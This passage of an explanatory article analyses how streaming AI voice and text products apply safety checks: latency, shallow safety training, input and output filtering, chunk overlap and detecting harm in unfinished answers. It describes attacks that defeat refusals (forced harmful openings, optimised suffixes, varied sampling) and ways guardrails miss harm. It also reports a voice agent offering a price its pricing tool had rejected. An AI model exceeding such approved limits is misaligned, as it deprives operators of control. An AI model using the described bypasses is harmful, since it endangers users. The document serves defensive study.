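Comparing text with a word list takes a computer almost no time, so this check can run on every token in any of the systems above. It can't catch the bleach advice, though, because "bleach" and "vinegar" are ordinary words in an answer about cleaning.

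Small classifiers are the most capable checks that fit the time available in every case. The times in the table come from seven versions of StreamGuard, with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters, running on a high-end graphics processor. The slowest takes 9.5 milliseconds. The model in the illustration produces a token every 12.5 milliseconds, so even that classifier could judge the answer again at every token. Running the classifier remotely adds network delay. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured about 42 milliseconds for a round trip to the entry point of OpenAI's service. With that delay, a classifier would take around 50 milliseconds in total, which is still fast enough for a cascade but too slow for Moshi's 45-millisecond gap.

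Review by a second large model takes longer, because the reviewer must read the answer and write a verdict. The freight agents' language model needed nearly 0.7 seconds to produce its first words, and a one-word verdict from a similar model should take about as long. Letting the reviewer reason first could add another 1.2 seconds, judging by the difference between GPT-Realtime-2's lowest and highest settings. A 0.7-second review before the first word would increase the tutorial's 900-millisecond delay to 1.6 seconds. During a long answer from a text-first system, the review adds no delay for the listener. With $g=24$ and a $d$ of 2 seconds, only the first 2.1 seconds of speech are at risk.

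Fact-checking adds a lookup. In the freight experiment, a tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds to a reply, and a verdict would bring that to about 1.7 seconds. Checking facts on the open web would probably take longer, because the experiment's tools only had to consult a small negotiation program, and most of the added time presumably went on the language model's extra work. A two-minute answer still leaves time for quite a lot of checking. If the answer made one checkable claim every ten words, the voice would reach a new claim every four seconds, and a guardrail that needed 1.7 seconds per claim could stay ahead of it.

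One of those tools checked each price before the agent offered it and rejected anything above 21,000 pesos. Pipecat and LiveKit usually waited in silence for the result. GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits, and in 65% of the replies that depended on a price or compensation result, it started speaking before the result arrived. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. A one-second check works only if the agent waits for the result and follows it.

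Human review isn't practical during a live conversation. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would finish the 300-word answer in 72 seconds, well before the voice did, and could press a stop button along the way. But every conversation would need its own attentive reviewer, and with a model like Moshi, the reviewer would see each word no sooner than the user heard it. In a service with millions of users, people can realistically review only a sample of conversations after they end, or the rare request that can wait several minutes for an answer.

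## Safety work done before the first word

If a second large model reviews a reply before the first word is spoken, the caller waits about 0.7 seconds longer. Safety training can take weeks, but it adds nothing to the wait because it ended before the call began. However, training takes money and computing power, and it can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### Training the model that speaks

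Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on example answers and then rewarding it for the kinds of answer that people prefer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that this mostly changed how answers begin. They took safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, and compared each with the raw model it came from. For a harmful request $x$ and a harmful answer $y$, they measured how far the two models disagreed about the token at position $k$:

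$$D_k=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $\pi$ stands for a model's probabilities for the next token. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models assign the same probabilities. It was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. So once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained model tended to continue it much as the raw model would have.

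The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and these opening words strongly affected the rest of the reply. When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which had no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they made the safety-trained model begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

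The training methods help explain this. People who write example answers don't normally give half of a bomb recipe and then refuse to finish it. Reward-based training scores only the answers that the model itself produces, so a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written later. In terms of probabilities, a harmful answer $h$ has a first token $h_1$ and a remainder $h_{>1}$:

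$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone, even if the second factor stays at 1.

For a voice product, a refusal at the first word is ideal when the request is plainly harmful, because the exposure is zero and the refusal adds no delay. But a question about limescale gives the model no reason to refuse. If its safety training affects only the opening, that training won't help when the second sentence gets to the bleach. (Qi and colleagues tested harmful requests, so their results don't show how often answers to harmless ones go wrong.)

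### Recovering partway through an answer

Qi and colleagues then trained the Llama model to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. They used 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse at once. Otherwise, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer with no transition, so a bomb recipe might break off after its first ingredient with "I cannot fulfill your request." They also included ordinary questions with the model's own earlier answers, to keep it from becoming less useful.

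They attacked the model before and after this training and counted how often it gave harmful answers:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The training helped least against optimised suffixes, which are strings, found by a program, that make the model comply when added to a request. It reduced the model's general ability only slightly, with the win rate against an older model on ordinary tasks falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

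The last row is probably the most relevant to everyday products. Choosing tokens at random can make a model fail to refuse a request it would usually refuse, and the attackers deliberately varied the settings to make this more likely.

In speech, a recovery can come too late. A hundred tokens is about 75 words, or 30 seconds of talking, and a model that refuses at that point may already have said something dangerous. A text-first system that generates text well ahead of its speech could detect the refusal and drop the unspoken words before it. Moshi pronounces each word almost as soon as it produces it, so it would already have said most of those words.

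Recovery training also becomes less effective in longer answers. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) trained a model to misbehave, collected harmful answers from it that averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and had other models continue those answers from various points. A refusal within the next 50 tokens counted as a recovery. After 500 tokens of harmful text, which would take about two and a half minutes to speak, an ordinary Gemma model refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, so about half the answers still continued. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, refused less than 25% of the time after only 100 tokens.

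Training a model in stages may suppress unsafe tokens further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares this method with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The measurements ended at token 128, roughly 38 seconds into a spoken answer, so they don't show whether the effect lasts through a long explanation.

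In the experiments with forced openings, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer themselves, which someone talking to a consumer voice product normally can't do. These tests measure how well a model recovers from a bad start, so a model that rarely starts badly could score poorly and still be fairly safe in practice.

Later training can also undo earlier safety training. After Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model further on a harmless set of dialogue summaries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Gemma's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the first few tokens of the model's answers, Llama's rate rose only to 3.2%, and it learned to summarise almost as well as without the penalty. A developer who turns a safety-trained text model into a voice model also trains it further, so there is good reason to repeat the safety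 tests on the finished voice model.

### Checking the request

A guardrail can also check the user's request, and in a cascaded or turn-based system it can do so while the model prepares a reply. Suppose the check takes $c$ seconds. The user's words are ready $i$ seconds before the system decides that the turn has ended, and the model then takes $m$ seconds to produce its first words. The check delays the reply by

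$$\max(0,\;c-i-m)$$

In the freight-negotiation calls, $i$ was about 0.34 seconds in a typical LiveKit reply and $m$ was about 0.68, so an input check could have taken roughly one second without delaying the reply. A small classifier on a remote server would take a twentieth of that time. Even a review by a second large model would fit, but if that model reasoned first and took two seconds, the caller would wait about one second longer.

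When the check flags a request, the system discards whatever the model has begun to write. This wastes some computation, but the user hasn't heard any of the discarded response.

An input check can miss danger because the request may not reveal it. The question about limescale would pass any reasonable check, and it should. Disguised requests are another problem. Zhang and colleagues recorded a Llama model's internal states during harmful and harmless conversations and plotted them in two dimensions. Immediately after the request, the two kinds of conversation overlapped. The researchers then interrupted the answers at various points by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn, and recorded the internal state there. The longer the answer had run, the more clearly the harmful conversations separated from the harmless ones.

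A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a classifier would find in the full data, so the overlap doesn't prove that input checks must fail on these requests. But it makes sense that harm is easier to recognise once there is an answer, because a request for a scene in a chemistry thriller could lead to a vague paragraph or to working instructions.

A guardrail that reads only the latest message will also miss a conversation that turns harmful gradually. OpenAI reports that its recordings of real voice users often include long histories and persistent attempts to steer the model towards unsafe output. The guardrail therefore has to read the earlier turns too, so each check covers more text.

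Full duplex removes much of the free second, because the model may start to answer before the user has finished asking. A developer could make the model wait for the complete request, but this would lose some of the quick turn-taking that full duplex is meant to provide. Or the guardrail could recheck the request after each new word. At 150 words a minute and 10 milliseconds per check, this would take only 25 milliseconds of computing per second of speech.

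Half a request can be misleading. A guardrail that judged "How do I kill a child" would stop the assistant before the programmer got to "process in Linux". A partial request can also seem safer than the full one. "What should I use on the bathroom tiles" is harmless, but if the user adds "now that I've put bleach on them", a safe answer has to take the bleach into account. When the user adds something during the answer, the new check may finish only after the model has started responding to it, too late to prevent an unsafe response from starting.

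Delegation restores part of the advantage, because the stronger model gets a defined task and has time to work on it. OpenAI states that the resulting work reflects the stronger model's safety training, but what the voice model says in the meantime depends on its own training.

### Limiting what the product can say

A developer can also restrict the product to pre-approved replies. A pharmacy's telephone line might have 200 approved sentences, which a pharmacist could read in an afternoon. A freely generated reply of 40 tokens, with 100,000 possible tokens at each position, could take $100{,}000^{40}=10^{200}$ forms. Most would be gibberish, but even the sensible ones would be too numerous to read. Scripted replies are a form of inspect-then-deliver in which the replies are inspected before anyone asks a question. They can also be faster than generated ones, because the product can play a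 recording.

Many useful replies include details that change, such as a price or an appointment time. A script can leave a slot for such a detail, but the developer then has to control what fills it. In the freight calls, GPT-Live made an unapproved offer of 24,000 pesos. A scripted offer with a price that only the pricing tool could fill in would have prevented this, though the caller would have had to wait for the tool.

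Scripts are most useful when the wording matters and the right response varies little, such as when someone in immediate danger needs to know how to reach emergency help. For example, GPT-Live can play a spoken safety message during a call, though deciding when to play one is the hard part.

In August 2026, the AI research organisation Transluce published a mental-health test that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better than older ones when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. An obvious crisis is also where it is easiest to tell that a recorded helpline message should be played. A request for a suicide scene is harder to judge, because it may come from a novelist, for whom the message would be pointless, or from someone describing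 their own plans, for whom it might be exactly right.

Voice products can limit the sound of a reply as well as its words. A model that generates sound directly might imitate a real person, and OpenAI listed unauthorised voice generation among the risks of GPT-4o in 2024. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing only a few preset voices, and can add a classifier to check that the model uses them. Not every product has this limit, since OpenAI offers custom voices in the developer version of GPT-Live-1. Preset voices also don't prevent a model from giving dangerous advice.

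Limits on tools reduce what a voice model can do beyond talking. At launch, GPT-Live could not run code and had no broad access to tools except through the models it delegates to. OpenAI cited this as one reason it considered the voice models' own cybersecurity risk highly constrained, and said it would reassess the safeguards before enabling more tools. Its Safety Advisory Group also concluded that neither GPT-Live model, operating without delegation, could plausibly reach the company's "High" risk level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. But users of the full product can still reach a stronger model by asking a hard question that the voice model delegates, and safety then depends on the stronger model's safeguards.

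### How GPT-Live performed

OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, published in July 2026, compares the two new models with the versions of Advanced Voice Mode they replaced, using two sets of tests. For the first, OpenAI used recordings from people who had agreed to share their voice conversations. OpenAI removed personal details, transcribed the audio, generated each model's response and evaluated it for safety. For the second, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, focusing on policy boundaries and rare cases, and converted them into speech.

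OpenAI meant both sets to be hard. It built the first around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses, and aimed the second at areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. The scores therefore don't show how often the products fail in ordinary use. The system card doesn't define the scores, but they are probably shares of responses judged safe. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes similar tests, in which a language model checks whether each response breaks the relevant policy.

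In each cell below, the older model's score comes first and GPT-Live's second.

| Category | Recorded, full model | Recorded, mini | Synthetic, full model | Synthetic, mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.97 → 0.95 | 0.76 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.95 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.47 → 0.81 |
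| Personal data | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.79 → 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.72 → 0.89 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 → 0.96 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.98 | 0.71 → 0.96 |
| Gore | not reported | not reported | 0.61 → 0.97 | 0.80 → 0.96 |
| Hate | not reported | not reported | 0.87 → 1.00 | 0.82 → 0.98 |

If the scores are shares of safe responses, the unsafe share on synthetic prompts about illicit behaviour fell from 37% to 3% for both sizes of model. Results on mental health prompts also improved, but the full model still failed on 16% of the synthetic ones.

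The recorded test probably favors the new models. OpenAI chose the prompts because the old models had trouble with cases like these, so another model of equal quality would tend to score higher simply by making different mistakes. Even with that advantage, GPT-Live-1's score fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance, which concerns unhealthy dependence on the assistant, and GPT-Live-1 mini's fell from 0.97 to 0.95 on sexual content.

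OpenAI notes that neither decline is statistically significant, but significance depends partly on the number of prompts, which the system card doesn't give. By the usual test for comparing two proportions, a fall from 0.88 to 0.82 becomes significant at about 270 prompts per model, so this category probably had fewer. The result is consistent with either no change or a real decline that the test was too small to confirm.

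On synthetic prompts, the same model's emotional-reliance score rose from 0.72 to 0.91. OpenAI says such differences arise because synthetic prompts present clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often ambiguous and have a longer history. That seems plausible here, because dependence on an assistant develops over many exchanges and may be hard to see in any single reply. It also suggests developers shouldn't rely on synthetic tests alone.

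OpenAI ran the evaluations with delegation available, as in the real product. The scores therefore cover the voice model and its stronger partner together, and don't show how safe the voice model is when it answers alone. In a separate exercise that looked more directly at training, people inside and outside OpenAI tried to provoke unsafe behaviour in several languages, with no system-level safeguards in place. They started before the models had any safety training, to get a baseline, and completed two more rounds as the safeguards improved. Their tests included childlike voices, impersonation, attempts to identify a speaker, scams and distorted audio.

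The GPT-Live models' handling of voice cloning and impersonation complied with OpenAI's policies by default. Early findings led the company to concentrate on areas such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It reports that later rounds of testing confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no figures. Emotional reliance was still the lowest-scoring category for both models on recorded prompts.

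These results describe the July models. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a system card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1.

### Spoken and typed requests

Developers have more experience making text models safe, and targeted training has worked well there. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default text model in October 2025 after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour. The GPT-Live results don't show whether a voice model built with the same methods would be equally safe, because OpenAI compared voice models only with other voice models.

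A fair comparison would give one model the same requests both spoken and typed. OpenAI's synthetic prompts would suit this well because each began as text. Any difference in the scores would then come from how the model received the request. With the recorded prompts, it isn't clear from OpenAI's description whether the models heard the audio or read the transcript. If they read the transcript, the test left out tone, hesitation and background noise.

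Some spoken requests have no typed equivalent. The same words may call for a different answer if the speaker sounds like a child, but a text guardrail would miss this because the transcript doesn't include the voice. A good score on typed requests is therefore only weak evidence that a voice product is safe.

### Why a good score can't certify an answer

Safety training lowers the rate of harmful answers, but it can't guarantee that the next one will be safe. The same request can get a safe answer in testing and an unsafe one later, because token choice is partly random. A perfect test result also leaves some uncertainty. If a model passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate $p$ comes from

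$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be 1%, so GPT-Live-1 may still produce hateful speech despite its score of 1.00 on hate. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is unsafe, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. At that rate, a service that gave a billion answers a week would still produce about 1,000 unsafe ones.

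Adding an input check reduces unsafe answers further, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Suppose a trained model answers 3% of a set of harmful requests unsafely, and an input check misses 10% of the same requests. If the two failures were independent, 0.3% of the requests would lead to an unsafe answer. But a disguise that works on the model may well work on the check too. In the worst case, the check would miss every request the model answers unsafely, and the figure would stay at 3%.

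## Holding back, releasing and withdrawing output

Safety training and input checks still let some unsafe answers through, so a developer also has to decide when to send the model's output to the user. The system can hold back the whole answer until it passes a check, or release it in chunks, checking each one first. It can also release text immediately and check it at the same time, and some products then delete text that fails.

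The waits in this table are for a 400-token answer from a model that writes 80 tokens a second. The figures in the exposure column apply only if the check catches the problem.

| Policy | What the user sees | Added wait | Exposure | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | Nothing, then the full answer | 5 s plus the check | None | The user gives up waiting |
| Release checked chunks of 200 tokens | Text in bursts | 2.5 s plus the check | Any part of the problem in an earlier chunk | Harm spreads over several chunks |
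| Release at once, check alongside | Smooth text that may stop suddenly | None | Everything sent before the stop | The check finishes too late |
| Release at once, withdraw on failure | Smooth text that may vanish | None | Everything sent before the deletion | The user has already read or copied it |

### Checking before release

OpenAI's framework holds the whole answer by default until it has been checked. Apart from the wait, the main drawback is that the user loses the entire answer if one sentence is wrongly flagged.

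Microsoft and Amazon check output in chunks by default. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure OpenAI collects text in a buffer, runs its filters, and then sends the text or returns an error, repeating these steps until the answer ends. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar default for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

Users can notice when a service holds text back to check it. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for web developers, lists slow text "in big chunks" as a problem and passes on the advice to switch Microsoft's filter to its asynchronous mode. Text then arrives more smoothly because the service no longer checks it before release. The page also suggests the smoothStream function, which spreads text out after it arrives. This would make the text look smoother without weakening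 the check, though it wouldn't shorten the initial wait.

The wait depends on the chunk size. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default of 200 tokens, with sample settings of 50 for speed and 300 for safety. At 80 tokens a second, these chunks take 2.5, 0.6 and 3.75 seconds to fill. Bedrock's agents use much smaller chunks, 50 characters by default according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is about eight words, which take roughly 0.14 seconds to generate at the same speed.

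A small chunk gives the guardrail less context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks such as hallucination detection, and warns that with chunks of 128 tokens the guardrail may miss violations that run from one chunk into the next.

In a voice system that writes text ahead of its speech, only the first chunk needs to be small. A 20-token chunk takes a quarter of a second to write and about six seconds to say. In that time the model can write another 200 tokens in 2.5 seconds, leaving more than three seconds to check them. NVIDIA's configuration uses one chunk size for the whole answer, so a developer would have to build the smaller first chunk separately. It wouldn't help a model that writes as slowly as Moshi, where even a 10-token chunk would mean about three seconds of silence.

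### Harm that crosses a chunk boundary

Suppose a model is about to reveal someone's private telephone number, 020 7946 0018, and the first 200-token chunk ends after "020 7946". If the guardrail checks each chunk separately, the first contains only part of the number and the second opens with "0018", which could be almost anything. Both chunks pass, and the user gets the complete number.

NVIDIA's software deals with this by carrying the last 50 tokens of each chunk over into the next check:

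| Check | Tokens checked | New tokens | Digits the guardrail can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1–200 | 1–200 | 020 7946 |
| Second | 151–400 | 201–400 | 020 7946 0018 |

The second check now covers the whole number, so the guardrail can block the second chunk. The user has the first seven digits, leaving 10,000 possibilities for the last four. The block only works if the system checks each chunk before sending it. Under NVIDIA's default, the user has all eleven digits before the second check begins.

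Overlap helps less with a threat. If the first chunk ends at "If you talk to the police, I will", the second check can catch "burn your house down", but the reader has already seen the first half, which is menacing on its own. The system could avoid this by holding back the last few tokens of each chunk until the next check is done. To be sure that no part of an $\ell$-token passage goes out before the guardrail has received all of it, the system has to hold back $\ell-1$ tokens. For the telephone number, that is seven tokens out of 200, which a reader would hardly notice.

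The length of the overlap also limits what the guardrail can catch. With an overlap of $c$ tokens and chunks longer than that, any passage of up to $c+1$ tokens appears whole in at least one check. (If a boundary splits the passage, at most $c$ of its tokens come before the boundary, and the overlap carries all of them into the next check.) NVIDIA's default therefore covers any passage of up to 51 tokens, or about 38 words. The buffer component in NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer* defaults to chunks of 10 tokens with an overlap of 5. With those values, only passages of up to six tokens are guaranteed to appear whole in a check, so the guardrail might miss the telephone number.

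Dangerous advice can be much more spread out. Suppose an answer says at token 100 to fill a bucket with diluted bleach, and at token 230 to add vinegar. The first check covers only the bleach and the second only the vinegar. The guardrail could catch the combination if every check went back to the start of the answer. With 50-token chunks, it would then process 1,800 tokens to check a 400-token answer, unless it could reuse its earlier work.

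Overlap supplies only earlier text, so it can't prevent a false positive that occurs because the checker hasn't seen the next words. A chunk that ends at "I'm going to kill you" may fail the check even though the next words are "at Scrabble tonight". Dividing the text at the ends of sentences would prevent most of these mistakes, and some voice systems already do this for the synthesiser.

### The broadcast delay

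Live radio and television have used hold-backs for decades. A live programme often goes out several seconds late (traditionally seven) so that an operator can mute an obscenity before the audience hears it. That is long enough to catch a swear word, which the operator recognises at once, but not a false claim that someone has to look up.

Even a long delay doesn't help if nobody notices the problem. In February 2026 the BBC broadcast the Bafta film awards on a two-hour delay, according to Good Morning America's *BBC apologizes after airing racial slur in 2026 BAFTAs broadcast* (2026). During the ceremony, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome had involuntarily shouted a racial slur twice within ten minutes. The BBC had planned for offensive language, and its editors heard one of the slurs and cut it, but the other was broadcast.

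Screen Daily reports that the BBC's director general told the chair of a parliamentary committee that nobody in the editing truck had heard the slur that went out in the BAFTAs broadcast. The director general said that when people told the editors someone had shouted a slur, the editors thought they meant the one already cut. The programme then stayed on the BBC's streaming service until 11.47 the next morning. The BBC's complaints unit found that this had made the offence worse, according to TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards*.

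Two hours is thousands of times longer than any hold-back a voice assistant could use. In the exposure formula, $d$ was infinite until someone recognised the problem, so no finite hold-back would have been enough. The mix-up over the two slurs is easier to prevent in software, because an automatic filter can mark exactly which words it flagged.

### Releasing first and checking alongside

In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, the system sends text as the model writes it, and the filters check it afterwards. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 words. A model writing 80 tokens a second produces that much text in 2.8 seconds. In that time, a person reading 250 words a minute reads about 12 words, and a voice speaks about seven. If the model writes only 10 tokens a second, the same amount of text takes 22 seconds, and the person can read more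 than 90 words.

In November 2023, customers had to apply for approval to use this mode (Microsoft, 2023). It is now open to all customers, though Microsoft recommends it for applications that need speed and that can remove text they have already shown.

The service also reports how much of the text it has fully checked. A voice application could speak only the words before that point, which would restore the check before delivery. After the first few seconds, the listener probably wouldn't notice a delay, because the text is generated so far ahead of the speech.

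Developers need to keep listening for filter results after the text ends. In Microsoft's sample of a harmless answer, the last results arrive after the message that marks the end of the text, so an application that stopped at that message could miss a late warning. In another sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the flag for copyrighted material covers nearly 1,000 characters. By the time the flag arrives, much of the song may be on the screen. Microsoft warns that its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims might not cover material flagged this late.

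Amazon's asynchronous mode blocks further chunks once it finds a problem, but it doesn't support masking, which replaces sensitive information such as a telephone number with a placeholder. The service can't mask text it has already sent.

NVIDIA gives two conflicting descriptions of its release-first default. According to its article, tokens reach the user as soon as the model generates them, but according to its configuration guide, the system waits for a chunk to fill, sends it and then checks it. If the guide is right, the user waits 2.5 seconds at our example speed and still receives unchecked text. A developer who relies on this setting would need to test it to know which description is correct.

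Anthropic runs classifiers that can stop a Claude model partway through a streamed answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stopped answer comes back with an ordinary success code, so a developer who monitors only error rates won't notice it. The refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered them, or clears the conversation. An application that deletes an answer from the screen may therefore have to change the conversation history as well.

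### Deleting an answer from the screen

The clearest examples of deletion come from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes a user asking about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. The app named the photograph and got as far as the word "Tiananmen" before a message cut it off. When DW asked about Taiwan, the chatbot's answer disappeared within seconds and "Let's talk about something else" took its place. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) also reports that the chatbot gave answers and then erased them.

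The deletions probably came from a separate check in DeepSeek's online service. Fortune (2025) found that a small version of the model, running on a laptop, would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the laptop version was a different model, built by training an existing open model on DeepSeek's output.

DeepSeek was enforcing political censorship, but a safety filter that deletes text after displaying it would have the same weakness, because people can copy the text before it disappears. PetaPixel and DW both published words that DeepSeek had tried to remove. Deletion also draws attention to the text, since someone who might have skimmed past a sentence will wonder why it vanished.

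Deletion also depends on how reliably and how early the check flags harmful output. If a product released everything immediately and deleted whatever StreamGuard flagged, about 40 of the 813 harmful responses in its test would stay on the screen permanently. Kavumba and colleagues found that it flagged about 20 more only after the end of the sentence in which the harm began, so the user could receive at least one complete harmful sentence before it was deleted. Even when the flag comes before that sentence ends, most of the sentence may already be visible.

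### Whether people can disregard what they have heard

People often keep believing information after someone retracts it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical experiment in which participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down after many fish died. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then explains that there was no evidence against the company. Many participants still agree that the company should take responsibility.

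*Enhancing misinformation correction* reports an experiment with 876 people, whose average opinion on an issue started at 4.08, close to neutral. It rose to 4.82 after they read misinformation and fell only to 4.62 after a retraction, so the retraction undid about 27% of the shift.

The effect sizes show the same pattern. Here, Cohen's $d$ is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. It was 0.67 for the misinformation, 0.26 for the retraction, and still 0.52 for the difference between the original and final opinions.

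Courts face a similar problem when a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence they shouldn't have heard. In 2006 the psychologist Nancy Steblay and colleagues published a meta-analysis of experiments on such instructions. It covered 48 studies with 8,474 participants, according to *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024). The evidence still affected verdicts after the instruction, an effect the meta-analysis described as small but "quite robust", as quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025). For evidence that favoured the prosecution, the instructions worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was illegally obtained.

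How strongly inadmissible evidence affects jurors depends on what they hear. In online experiments with 1,432 people in the United States, Engel and colleagues found that a recording from an unauthorised wiretap made guilty verdicts much more likely, while a defendant's earlier conviction never had a significant effect. The instructions and incentives they tried reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

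This helps explain a puzzling result from Sandberg, Neal and O’Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* They gave 624 people a written murder case in which the inadmissible evidence was also an earlier conviction:

| What participants read | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 43.5% |
| Evidence, with no objection | 44.7% |
| Evidence, with an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
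| Evidence, with the instruction and four further techniques | 37.2% |

The first three figures are too close to show that the evidence had any effect, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would have undone such an effect. The four techniques included explaining why the evidence was unreliable and asking participants to commit in advance to disregarding it. Together they lowered the conviction rate compared with the instruction alone, but the difference was barely significant on a one-sided test ($p=0.049$). The rate was also lower than among people who never read the evidence. If that difference is real, the techniques may have made people more reluctant to convict in general rather than helping them ignore the evidence.

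Sklansky (2013), a legal scholar, thinks critics expect too much of these instructions. Jurors can't forget on command, but the judge only asks them not to use what they heard, which is easier. An instruction can also be useful without working perfectly. Research on how people judge each other offers some support for this. In three experiments reported in *Did he or didn't he?*, a negative claim strongly damaged participants' impression of a person. After a retraction, a small effect remained in one experiment and none in the other two.

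None of these experiments involved a chatbot, but Sklansky's distinction is useful for deciding when a withdrawal is worth attempting. Someone who has just heard bad cleaning advice can safely remember it as long as they don't follow it, and knowing about the gas gives them good reason not to. A correction should therefore include what was wrong and why. If the system only deleted the text and changed the subject, as DeepSeek did, the reader could still assume that the advice was sound.

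A correction does nothing if the answer revealed a private telephone number or instructions for a weapon, because the information is accurate and a user who wanted it has no reason to disregard it. The system needs to check such output before releasing it, even if the user has to wait.

A voice product can't delete what it has already said, so it can withdraw a statement only by correcting it. If it has suggested mixing bleach and vinegar, for example, the correction might be "Don't mix those two, because together they give off chlorine gas." This takes about five seconds to say and has to come while the person is still listening, because someone who has hung up or gone to get the vinegar won't hear it.

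## Judging an answer that is not finished

A correction can't undo every kind of harm, so it is better to stop an answer before the harmful part reaches the user. To do this in a streaming product, the guardrail has to judge the answer from its beginning alone, which researchers call *partial detection*. Several groups have built classifiers for this since 2025. These classifiers score well on test sets with a large share of harmful answers, but in ordinary traffic, where hardly any answers are harmful, most of the answers they stopped would be harmless.

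### Why beginnings are hard to judge

The simplest approach is to rerun a classifier trained on whole answers each time the answer grows. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tried this with several models. Their largest classifier had a macro $F_1$ (the average of the $F_1$ scores for harmful and harmless answers) of 92.75 on whole answers and 78.60 on growing ones. It caught more of the harmful answers when they were growing, 98.4% compared with 92.3%, but its false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 36.8%.

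*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3Guard-Gen, a strong whole-answer guardrail. On one test set, it had an $F_1$ of 95.3 when it checked each full answer once. When it ran after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe answers at some point.

An unfinished answer is hard to judge partly because it often lacks the words that would show whether it is harmful. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guardrail that blocks a text at "how to overdose" when the text is about preventing overdoses. A guardrail can also miss harmful text, because someone trying to trick the model can have it express a harmful plan in words that each look innocent.

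Training adds a further problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, consider two training answers that share a harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful later. If each label describes the whole answer, the classifier sees the same opening once as harmful and once as harmless. More generally, if a share $q$ of the answers with that opening turn harmful, the usual training loss for a prediction $p$ averages

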